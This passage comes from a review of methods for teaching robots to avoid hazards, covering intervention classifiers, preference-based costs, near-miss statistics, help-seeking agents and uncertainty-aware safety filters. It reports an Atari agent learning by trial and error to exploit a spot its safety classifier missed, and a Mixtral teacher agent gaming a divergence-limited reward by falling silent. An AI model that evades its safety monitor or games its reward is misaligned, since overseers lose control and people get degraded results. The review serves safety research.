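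The researchers also tested the policies on real robots without further training. The failure-aware policy took a wheeled robot through three indoor courses without a collision. On a four-legged robot, it was the only one of the four policies to reach the goal. These tests covered only a handful of routes, so they show that the policy can transfer to another machine but not how often it would fail there.

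### Judging a run by the goal it missed

A robot can also fail by ending up in the wrong place. Suppose it sets out for the packing table and arrives at the loading dock. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, an existing method, uses this run only as a successful example of reaching the dock. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to lower the estimated chance that the same actions lead to the table.

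To do this, the robot has to judge how far it ended up from its goal. It uses its own runs to learn a similarity measure that treats two states as close if they occur within a few steps of each other, so nobody has to supply a reward or a distance. In a test with an obstacle, agents that learned from both relabelled successes and missed goals did best. Those that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck, and those that learned only from missed goals improved slowly.

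Because missing the table is harmless, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a circular danger zone in the middle of the space, where direct routes often crossed it. During training, they assigned no chance of success to any action that would have entered the zone. Some versions of the method also blocked such actions or replaced them with safe ones. They then switched off all enforcement and recorded 5,000 test runs for each version. Almost all versions reached their goals accurately while staying out of the zone's inner core.

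The robot had learned to avoid the zone even without a filter to stop it, although the method offers no formal guarantee that it will. But the researchers had given the program the zone's location, so the experiment tests whether a robot still avoids a known hazard once the filter is gone. It does not show how the robot would find a hazard itself.

### Interventions as labels

A human overseer can stop an action before it does harm, and the decision to stop it is useful data. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) presented an early method that learns from such decisions. Two of the researchers watched agents learn to play three Atari games, frame by frame, for about 4.5 hours, and replaced any action they considered catastrophic with a safe one. The program stored every state and proposed action, and whether the human had blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker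 learned to imitate these decisions, then took over from the humans for the rest of training. The researchers set its threshold for blocking low, accepting some needless blocks to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

In principle, the overseer never has to define danger. A warehouse supervisor who sees a robot heading for a lift shaft can stop it without having considered that hazard beforehand.

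In Pong and Space Invaders the agents caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 5 per 1,000 frames without oversight to 0.1. An earlier version of the Blocker did worse. Dying on the first level let the agent replay it and score more points, and after 16 million frames the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. An agent rewarded for a forbidden action will tend to find, by trial and error, cases where the classifier fails to block it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

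Agents trained with large penalties but no blocking kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was when it went without one, which is an argument for leaving a safety filter on permanently.

Human time limits the approach. The hours of oversight C are

$$C = t\times\rho\times N,$$

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A machine that is already fairly safe thus needs far more watching for each new lesson.

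The experiments covered only catastrophes that a last-moment action could avert. A supervisor watching a heavily loaded robot would have to intervene several metres before the danger, when the robot's behaviour may still look normal.

Later methods use the interventions in other ways. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the moment a human takes over as a negative reward, so the human's correction need not be a good one. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections as additional demonstrations. People also take over when a robot is merely getting nowhere, so a takeover is an ambiguous sign of danger. In most of these systems someone still has to watch the whole time. (A robot that asks before acting would spare people the watching, but it would have to know when to ask.)

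### Comparing runs

People who could neither state a limit nor drive the robot themselves may still be able to say which of two recordings looks safer. Methods that learn from such comparisons commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. If Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned costs of two runs, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C_1-\hat C_2}} .$$

If two runs have equal costs, the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If one run's cost is 2 points lower, the model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the costs until the model predicts people's choices well.

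Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that ranking runs correctly by cost is not enough for a constrained Markov decision process, because the limit applies to the average cost. Accidents tend to cascade (a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others), so a few runs have very high costs. Suppose nine runs cost 2 each and a tenth costs 62. Their average is 8, which exceeds a limit of 5. A learned cost function that gives the tenth run a cost of only 12 and leaves the others at 2 still ranks all ten correctly and places only the tenth above the limit. But it lowers the average to 3, so the policy wrongly appears to meet the limit.

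Their method also requires each run to be labelled safe or unsafe. The learned cost should be below zero for safe runs and above a positive number δ for unsafe ones. This gap, which they call a dead zone, pushes up the costs of unsafe runs, and the researchers prove that it gives the learned costs a heavier tail than training without it. In their tests, small values of δ left the costs too low and a large one made the robot too cautious, so the method adjusts δ during training until it predicts as many unsafe runs as people report.

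The table shows the mean true cost on three simulated navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets.

| Task (limit) | With dead zone | Standard comparisons | True cost known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach a goal (20) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 20.7 (23.5) |
| Push an object (35) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 36.2 (4.8) |
| Press a button (40) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 38.3 (9.0) |

On these tasks and three walking and running tasks, the standard model exceeded the limit in five of six cases, while the new method's average stayed within it in all six. In a preliminary test on a small language model, the new method raised the win rate for harmless answers from 76.5% to 82.1%, as judged by another language model.

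Li and colleagues assume that people's comparisons and labels contain no errors. A labeller who overlooks a danger, as the construction workers in the first section did with most chemical hazards, would teach the robot to overlook it too.

### Turning incident reports into rules

Many industries already have records of failures and near misses, written in ordinary language. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) converts such records into logical rules that a person can read and check. It studies runway incursions, in which an aircraft is on or near a runway where another could hit it. The dangerous cases come from reports in a US aviation safety database, and the safe ones from recordings of routine airport traffic.

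The method has four steps.

1. A language model translates each report into simple facts, such as that aircraft A is landing on a certain runway. A model that can interpret images does the same for annotated pictures of routine traffic.
2. A logic solver takes one report and one routine scene and looks for rules that classify the first as dangerous and the second as safe. If it finds none, the program discards the pair.
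3. The program adds the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps a pair only if a single set of rules can still classify everything correctly, if necessary after dropping some of that pair's examples.
4. It deletes any rule that explains less than a fifth as many dangerous cases as the best rule does.

The routine traffic is included to prevent absurd rules, such as one forbidding two aircraft from being at the same airport. Although every collision in the reports happened with two aircraft at the same airport, this is also normal in routine traffic.

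From 300 reports the program derived 15 rules. One predicts a collision if an aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it. The researchers tested the rules on 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples from 38 separate scenarios, 28 of them real. The rules caught 88.6% of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.0%, compared with 50.8% when the solver ran once on all the data. GPT-4o, writing rules directly from the reports, scored 70.4%, though it is a 2024 language model and a current one might do better. With only 10 reports, the full method caught 36.4% of the dangerous examples.

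The rules can use only a fixed vocabulary of 13 terms chosen by experts. Three only mark collisions, and the other ten describe where aircraft are and how runways relate. None describes visibility or speed. If fog caused an accident between two aircraft in ordinary positions, the accident would look the same as routine traffic in this vocabulary, so no rule could separate the two, and the program might discard the report as an extraction error. Deleting rules with little support also makes rare kinds of hazard harder to learn. The test could not detect either problem because the researchers had confirmed that the vocabulary was sufficient to classify every test scenario.

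### Estimating crashes from near misses

Road-safety researchers use near misses to estimate how many crashes to expect on a road where few or none have happened yet. They measure how close two vehicles came to crashing by the *time to collision*, the time until they would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious near miss.

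The step from conflicts to crashes relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Take the smallest time to collision in each event, and consider only events below a threshold u. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which they fall below u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A crash is an event in which the time to collision reaches zero, so with n events below the threshold, the expected number of crashes is

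$$N=n\,\Big(1+\frac{\xi\,u}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},\qquad\text{or}\qquad N=n\,e^{-u/\sigma}\ \text{ when }\xi=0 .$$

The scale σ determines how quickly events become rarer as they get closer to a collision. The shape ξ determines whether that rate changes as the collision gets closer. When ξ is zero, the rate is constant and the tail is exponential.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet records 200 events under 1.5 seconds per 100,000 km, with an exponential tail and a scale of 0.3 seconds. Each time the threshold drops by 0.3 seconds, 37% of the events remain, so about 74 are within 1.2 seconds and 27 within 0.9. Extending the tail to zero seconds, where a collision occurs, gives an estimate of 200 × e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 collisions per 100,000 km, without using any crash data.

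The same 200 events imply 4.7 collisions if the scale is 0.4 seconds, three and a half times as many as with 0.3, and only 0.1 if it is 0.2. If the events are independent, the 95% range for the scale is roughly 0.26 to 0.34 seconds, which corresponds to 0.6 to 2.5 collisions. With only 20 events, a true scale of 0.4 would be quite compatible with an estimate of 0.3.

The shape parameter matters at least as much. At a scale of 0.3 seconds, a shape of 0.1 raises the estimate from 1.3 collisions to 3.5, and a shape of −0.1 lowers it to 0.2. At −0.2, the probability of a collision under the formula is zero. Very close near misses would best distinguish these cases, but they are also the rarest.

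Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) encountered this sensitivity in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, a study of five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each junction, using a model trained on real driving, and extrapolated from the simulated conflicts to forecast crashes. At one junction, fitting each hour separately and averaging the forecasts gave 1.79 crashes a year, while pooling the five hours and fitting them together gave 0.01. The police had recorded an average of 1 a year there.

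The separate fits gave forecasts within the 95% range of the real crash rate at all five junctions, and the pooled fits did so at three. These ranges are wide, from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year for the junction just mentioned. Still, extrapolation was far more accurate than counting the simulated crashes, which gave 47,304 a year at a junction with fewer than three real ones. The model had learned from many human near misses but hardly any crashes, so only its near misses were realistic.

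Researchers have applied the same statistics to near misses on real roads, including some recorded by automated vehicles' sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that this work estimates crash risk but does not produce a constraint that a controller could follow. A company can use the estimate to identify a dangerous aisle, but someone still has to decide how slowly the robots should drive there.

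### Whether near misses and disasters have the same causes

Learning from near misses assumes that they arise in the same way as accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher who studied insurance data in the 1930s. As *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* recounts, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. A later version has 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses and 10 minor injuries for every major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

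Critics object that a ratio does not show causes. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director at General Motors said that the conditions behind deaths at the company were unrelated to sprains and strains, and that faith in Heinrich's triangle made it hard to convince senior management of this. ASSP's *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that, over about a decade, serious injuries and deaths declined much more slowly than minor injuries, which one would not expect if they had the same causes. But the evidence is mixed. Government researchers who examined more than 25,000 US mining establishments told ISHN, a trade magazine, that they found the triangle when they defined severity by days of work lost, but not when they used the regulator's categories.

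The dispute is largely about which events to put in the same triangle. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* gives the example of an object that falls from a crane, which may kill someone, graze them or miss. The near miss and the death have the same cause, and only luck separates them. The same is true when two cars brake just in time. But back strain among warehouse staff doesn't indicate how dangerous the lift shaft is. Near misses are therefore good evidence about the accidents they could have turned into, but a low count of them is no evidence about other dangers.

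### Near misses that count as successes

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers count these events as successes and so feel safer, even though chance played a part in the outcome. In other experiments, people who had come through a near miss chose less disaster insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. According to Newswise, this was true of experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the general public.

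The effect depends on how people see the event. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the finding that people take more risks when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The effect also does not always occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996. The study found no sign that this false alarm had made residents ignore the warning about Hurricane Fran later that year.

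Training data can also count near misses as successes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues stored every run that reached its goal as a success, including any that almost hit something. If no recorded collision happened in similar circumstances, nothing in the data teaches the critic to score such a run lower, and the policy will copy it. People who label or compare runs may also rate a near miss as safe because it ended well. Recording the smallest time to collision in every run avoids part of this problem, since the measurement doesn't depend on whether the run succeeded.

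### Measuring closeness to an unknown harm

Measuring how close an event came to harm requires knowing which harm to measure. Time to collision covers only collisions. A robot that rolls past the open lift shaft with a wheel near the edge has a long time to collision because there is nothing in front of it to hit. A warehouse that tracked only this number would record a near miss with a forklift but overlook one with the shaft.

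Interventions and comparisons partly avoid the need for a formula for danger, because a supervisor can react to a hazard without one. The method then relies on the supervisor's knowledge and can cover only dangers that the supervisor recognises in time.

Learning from actual failures takes less foresight, because people only have to recognise the harm after it has happened. Staff who find a crushed parcel can trace the damage back to a cause that nobody had considered. This works when the damage is visible and appears soon after the action that caused it. If a robot's brakes slowly shed harmful dust, every recorded delivery will look like a success, so the failure data will contain no evidence of the hazard.

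## Holding back or asking for help when the situation is new

A robot cannot learn from safe deliveries or accident records about an unseen kind of hazard, such as the lift shaft before anything has fallen in. A better learning algorithm would not solve this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that even Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data, must stay uncertain about its environment.

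The robot can still detect that the shaft is unlike anything it has encountered. It can then keep its distance, stop, or ask someone for help. This doesn't require anyone to identify the hazard beforehand or an accident to happen first.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers check a reward in the settings they have in mind, so it may be a poor guide elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designers want, not as a definition of it.

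In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

Suppose the reward of a run ξ is a weighted sum w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists features such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the weights the designer really wants, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and M̃ the setting in which she tested them. The model of the designer is

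$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\ \big|\ \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\,\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is over the runs a robot following w̃ would make in the test setting. A designer is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour there that is good by her true standards, and β describes how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

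No run in the test setting touches lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Every lava weight therefore explains the written reward equally well, so the robot learns nothing about which is right. The grass weight did affect the test runs, so the robot can narrow it down.

Being unsure about a hazard does not by itself make a robot avoid it. Suppose that crossing lava saves 4 points and that the reward weight on lava could be anything from −10 to +10 with equal probability. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and pick the route that does best under the worst of them. If the sample includes a weight near −10, the robot goes around.

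The experiments used grid maps with 5% lava. The robot avoided the lava both when it had a separate feature for each terrain and in a harder version with only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava detector. Both this robot and one that took its instructions literally did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label a lava cell as the target. A warehouse robot would have the same problem if its map software had to label the open shaft as either floor or shelf.

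### Planning for the worst plausible world

A robot may know what its designers want and still not know what its actions will do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that is cautious about this second kind of ignorance. It has a set of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any history of actions. The agent gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

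1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.
3. It estimates how much reward a *mentor* would collect, meaning a person or a policy already known to be safe. To do so, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor's estimate beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of zero.

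The third step is there because pessimism discourages exploration, and a mentor can demonstrate actions the agent would not risk.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a robot falling down the shaft. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here μ_E is a world model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the probability the agent gave this model at the start. Until E happens, μ_E and the true model make identical predictions, so every observation before then supports them equally. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models the agent plans for. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

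For example, if w(μ_E) is 0.001, setting β to 0.99999 keeps the risk below 1%. With β at 0.95, the formula guarantees nothing.

The designers don't have to describe E, or even recognise it when it happens. But the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that a program could detect E within the time and memory limits that define the set of models, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The mentor may still cause E, so the protection depends on how reliably the mentor avoids it.

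Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They give no bound on how long either takes.

This agent's set of models has to be enormous to be likely to include the true world. It might contain, for example, every world that a computer program could simulate. No computer could update the probabilities of all those models and search all policies for the one with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models, and they offer it as a pattern for approximations.

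### Staying close to an imitation of people

Keeping an agent close to human behaviour looks like a more practical precaution, and developers of language models have used it widely. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an imitator of people can fail in new situations. An imitator that has never seen what people do in some situation cannot rule out much. A careful one therefore gives some probability to actions that people would never take, especially simple ones, and the agent can take those actions to get reward while staying close to the imitator.

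According to the theorem, once something unprecedented has happened, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. It diverges from the imitator by roughly the length of a program that describes the reward, the new event and one further number, all of which can have short descriptions. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

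To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The agent earned reward when the student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. A budget limited how far the agent could diverge from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and silence scored a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the original model would show in roughly one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Another language model preferred the original model's teaching to the budget-10 agent's in 85% of comparisons. The experiment shows an agent exploiting simple behaviour to which its imitator still assigned some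 probability, although Mixtral is not a true Bayesian imitator and the resulting behaviour was rude rather than catastrophic.

They propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of a driver gives a 90% chance of turning left and 10% of turning right, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator then turns left 60% of the time, turns right 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. If the models disagree completely, as they might at the open shaft, every minimum is zero and the imitator always asks.

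If the true demonstrator is among the models considered, an agent kept close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator, and will only do things the demonstrator might have done. This imitator is also intractable to compute. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

### How often a careful agent has to ask

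An agent that asks for help with every decision is safe but useless. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when an agent can ask less and less often without becoming dangerous.

At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes these probabilities. The agent's success is measured by their product, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

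The agent needs some way to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^{m}(x))-\mu(x,\pi^{m}(x'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, πᵐ(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant that the agent does not need to know. If L is 0.02 per metre, following the mentor's advice for a situation half a metre away adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

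Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. The right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in the next, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

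They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It follows a policy's suggestion only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor what to do.

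For a fixed problem whose situations have n dimensions and stay within a bounded region, the guarantees are

$$\text{regret}=O\big(T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\big),\qquad \text{questions}=O\big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\log T\big).$$

The regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the share of steps with questions takes about 1,000 times as many steps in two dimensions and more than 4 trillion times as many in ten. These are upper limits and real tasks may be easier, but the guarantee alone is of little use for a robot with cameras, whose input has many more dimensions.

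This first result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to an agent that must also collect reward, in a world that is never reset and where some actions can't be undone. In their example of why the agent needs a mentor, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent on its own can't tell which is which. They prove that with a mentor, and under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

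### A safety filter that avoids what it cannot predict

Practical systems replace the set of all plausible worlds with a few neural networks. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces one such system, UNISafe, for robots that work from camera images.

A learned world model compresses each image into a list of numbers called a *latent state* and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to estimate the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, and overrides actions that would lead there. The predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one simulation, the training images never showed a car entering a forbidden rectangle. The model predicted that a car driving into the rectangle would jump to a safe place,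 so a filter that relies on this prediction will let the car enter.

UNISafe adds five to ten small networks that each predict the next latent state. They usually agree about familiar transitions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement u leaves out randomness that all of them expect, since a familiar event can have an uncertain outcome. UNISafe then defines the safety margin as

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\,\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\,\}.$$

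The first term is negative when the latent state z looks like a known failure. The second, in which κ is a positive constant, is negative when the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. The filter treats both cases as failures and works backwards from them, so it intervenes while the robot can still return to familiar states. A simple novelty alarm might sound too late for that.

The researchers set the threshold ε using runs held back from training, 30 of them for a real robot arm playing Jenga. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of steps stayed below, then set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. By a standard statistical argument, the filter will then accept at least 90% of steps as familiar in at least 90% of new runs of the same sort. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many dangerous new situations the filter will catch.

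In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives results over 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

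The method in the third row resembles the in-distribution barrier functions described earlier, which also learn only from safe runs. The cruder measure in the last row counts ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge. It prevented slightly more failures, but far more runs went unfinished.

On the real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with a filter that considered only known failures.

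These results mostly concern new ways of causing a known harm, since the Jenga training data already included 90 failures. A test with a simulated car came closer to an unseen kind of hazard. From 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden region, UNISafe learned to tell safe from unsafe states with 94% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the test favoured UNISafe, because the forbidden region was also the part of the map missing from the data.

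In another car experiment, the researchers varied how well the training data covered the hazard. With expert runs only, UNISafe's accuracy was 84%, while the filter that ignored uncertainty did no better than chance. After they added 500 random runs, some of which entered the obstacle, both filters reached 97%. Treating uncertain situations as unsafe therefore helped most when the data had few examples of failure.

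The uncertainty estimate from a fixed set of networks can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more cautious as the errors grow.

### New but harmless

Most new things are not dangerous, so a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid harmless things like fresh paint on the floor as well as hazards like a lift shaft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

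In Seo and colleagues' simulation, a car that had avoided the obstacle could drive off the edge of the mapped area, which was safe but unfamiliar. To keep the filter from penalizing this, they used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. On a real robot, somebody would have to know which unfamiliar places are safe.

How often caution leaves a task unfinished also depends on the controller. When Seo and colleagues added UNISafe to a controller that imitated safe runs of the block task, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%, so successes increased only from 52% to 57%. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) traces part of this problem to the latent state. If the latent state does not separate a safe action from a dangerous one, a filter calibrated to rarely let failures through must block both.

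A good measure of novelty reduces unnecessary caution. The Jenga robot carried on when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, because its networks still made similar predictions about what would happen, but it halted when they changed the scene drastically. Asking for help also makes unnecessary caution temporary. Once a mentor has driven over the fresh paint and rewards have continued, Cohen and Hutter's agent can discard the model in which driving over paint ends all reward.

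### Dangerous but familiar

Checking for novelty doesn't reveal a hazard like the harmful brake dust in the previous section. The networks' predictions agree and the nearest past situation is very similar, so the robot has no reason to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which concerns unprecedented events, doesn't apply either, because the dust has been escaping since the first delivery.

A new hazard can also look familiar because the robot's sensors or software miss or discard what makes it different. An open lift door may differ from a closed one by a few dark pixels, which a world model could discard when it compresses the image. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can be wrong even when a transition counts as familiar.

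Local generalisation rules out such cases by assuming that situations close together by the agent's measure of distance carry similar risks. Choosing a measure with that property takes some knowledge of what makes situations dangerous, much as choosing features did for CoCoRL.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping can be dangerous, as when a robot blocks a fire exit or a car stops on a railway crossing, but some methods assume without checking that inaction is safe. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because only differences in reward matter. In one version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the starting state a reward of zero under every possible set of weights. Standing still then carries no risk in the calculation, so the robot tends to stay put whenever it is very uncertain. In their comparison, using the average features of the training runs as the reference worked best.

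When even UNISafe's backup action leads to high uncertainty, the robot halts and calls a person. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a wooden tower, but less so for a vehicle at speed. The help-seeking agents have a better option because the mentor picks an action that suits the situation, but the theory assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act.

An agent that holds back can still help the user. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language-model agents usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness when they gathered information and then offered the user clear options. But across the training methods tested, including training for both goals at once, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness.

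### Whether the helper sees the hazard

All the guarantees for agents that ask for help compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor is available. People are least reliable in the situations where the agent would ask. The construction workers described earlier missed most chemical hazards, so if a robot asked them about a leaking drum, they might well tell it to carry on.

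Asking a mentor "what would you do here?" is safer than asking "may I do this?". Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches for mistakes may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, but would be unlikely to carry it out, simply because it is complicated. Their agent therefore asks for help by letting the mentor act. This protects against elaborate plans that no person would think of, but not against an open shaft in the dark, which the mentor could drive into as easily as the robot.

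An agent can ask a language model for help instead of a person. In *When to ASK* (2026), a trained agent does this when it is uncertain, so the quality of the help depends on what information the language model has about the danger.

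## Using general knowledge to recognise hazards that were never demonstrated

The open lift shaft is new to the warehouse robot, but people know that lift shafts are dangerous and have written about accidents in them. A large model trained on text and images has probably processed many of these accounts, and pictures of barriers and warning signs. If the robot can use that knowledge, it can keep away from the shaft even though no driver has demonstrated the danger, nothing has fallen in and nobody is there to ask.

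General knowledge could also reduce needless caution, by letting the robot cross fresh paint while keeping it out of the shaft.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *semantic safety* for the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A distance sensor cannot detect these hazards, because the danger depends on what the objects are.

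This approach requires the model to identify the hazard and the machine to then avoid it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

### From a camera image to a forbidden region

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup of water over a laptop. Ordinary collision avoidance would allow this because the air above the laptop is empty. The system in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four steps to forbid it.

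1. **Describe the scene.** A camera that also measures depth records the table from many angles. Software separates the objects, locates each one in three dimensions and gives it the best-fitting label from a fixed list.
2. **Propose what could go wrong.** The language model GPT-4o receives the name of the carried object, the name of one object on the table and a spatial relation such as "above". It answers whether the combination is unsafe. The program asks several times and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot may tilt what it is carrying and where it should take extra care.
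3. **Turn the answer into a constraint.** For "above the laptop", the program extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result.
4. **Enforce the constraint.** A safety filter running 45 times a second replaces any command that would take the cup into that region with the closest permitted one.

In the simplest case the surface is an ellipsoid, and the control barrier function is

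$$h=\Big(\frac{x}{a_x}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{y}{a_y}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{z}{a_z}\Big)^2-1 ,$$

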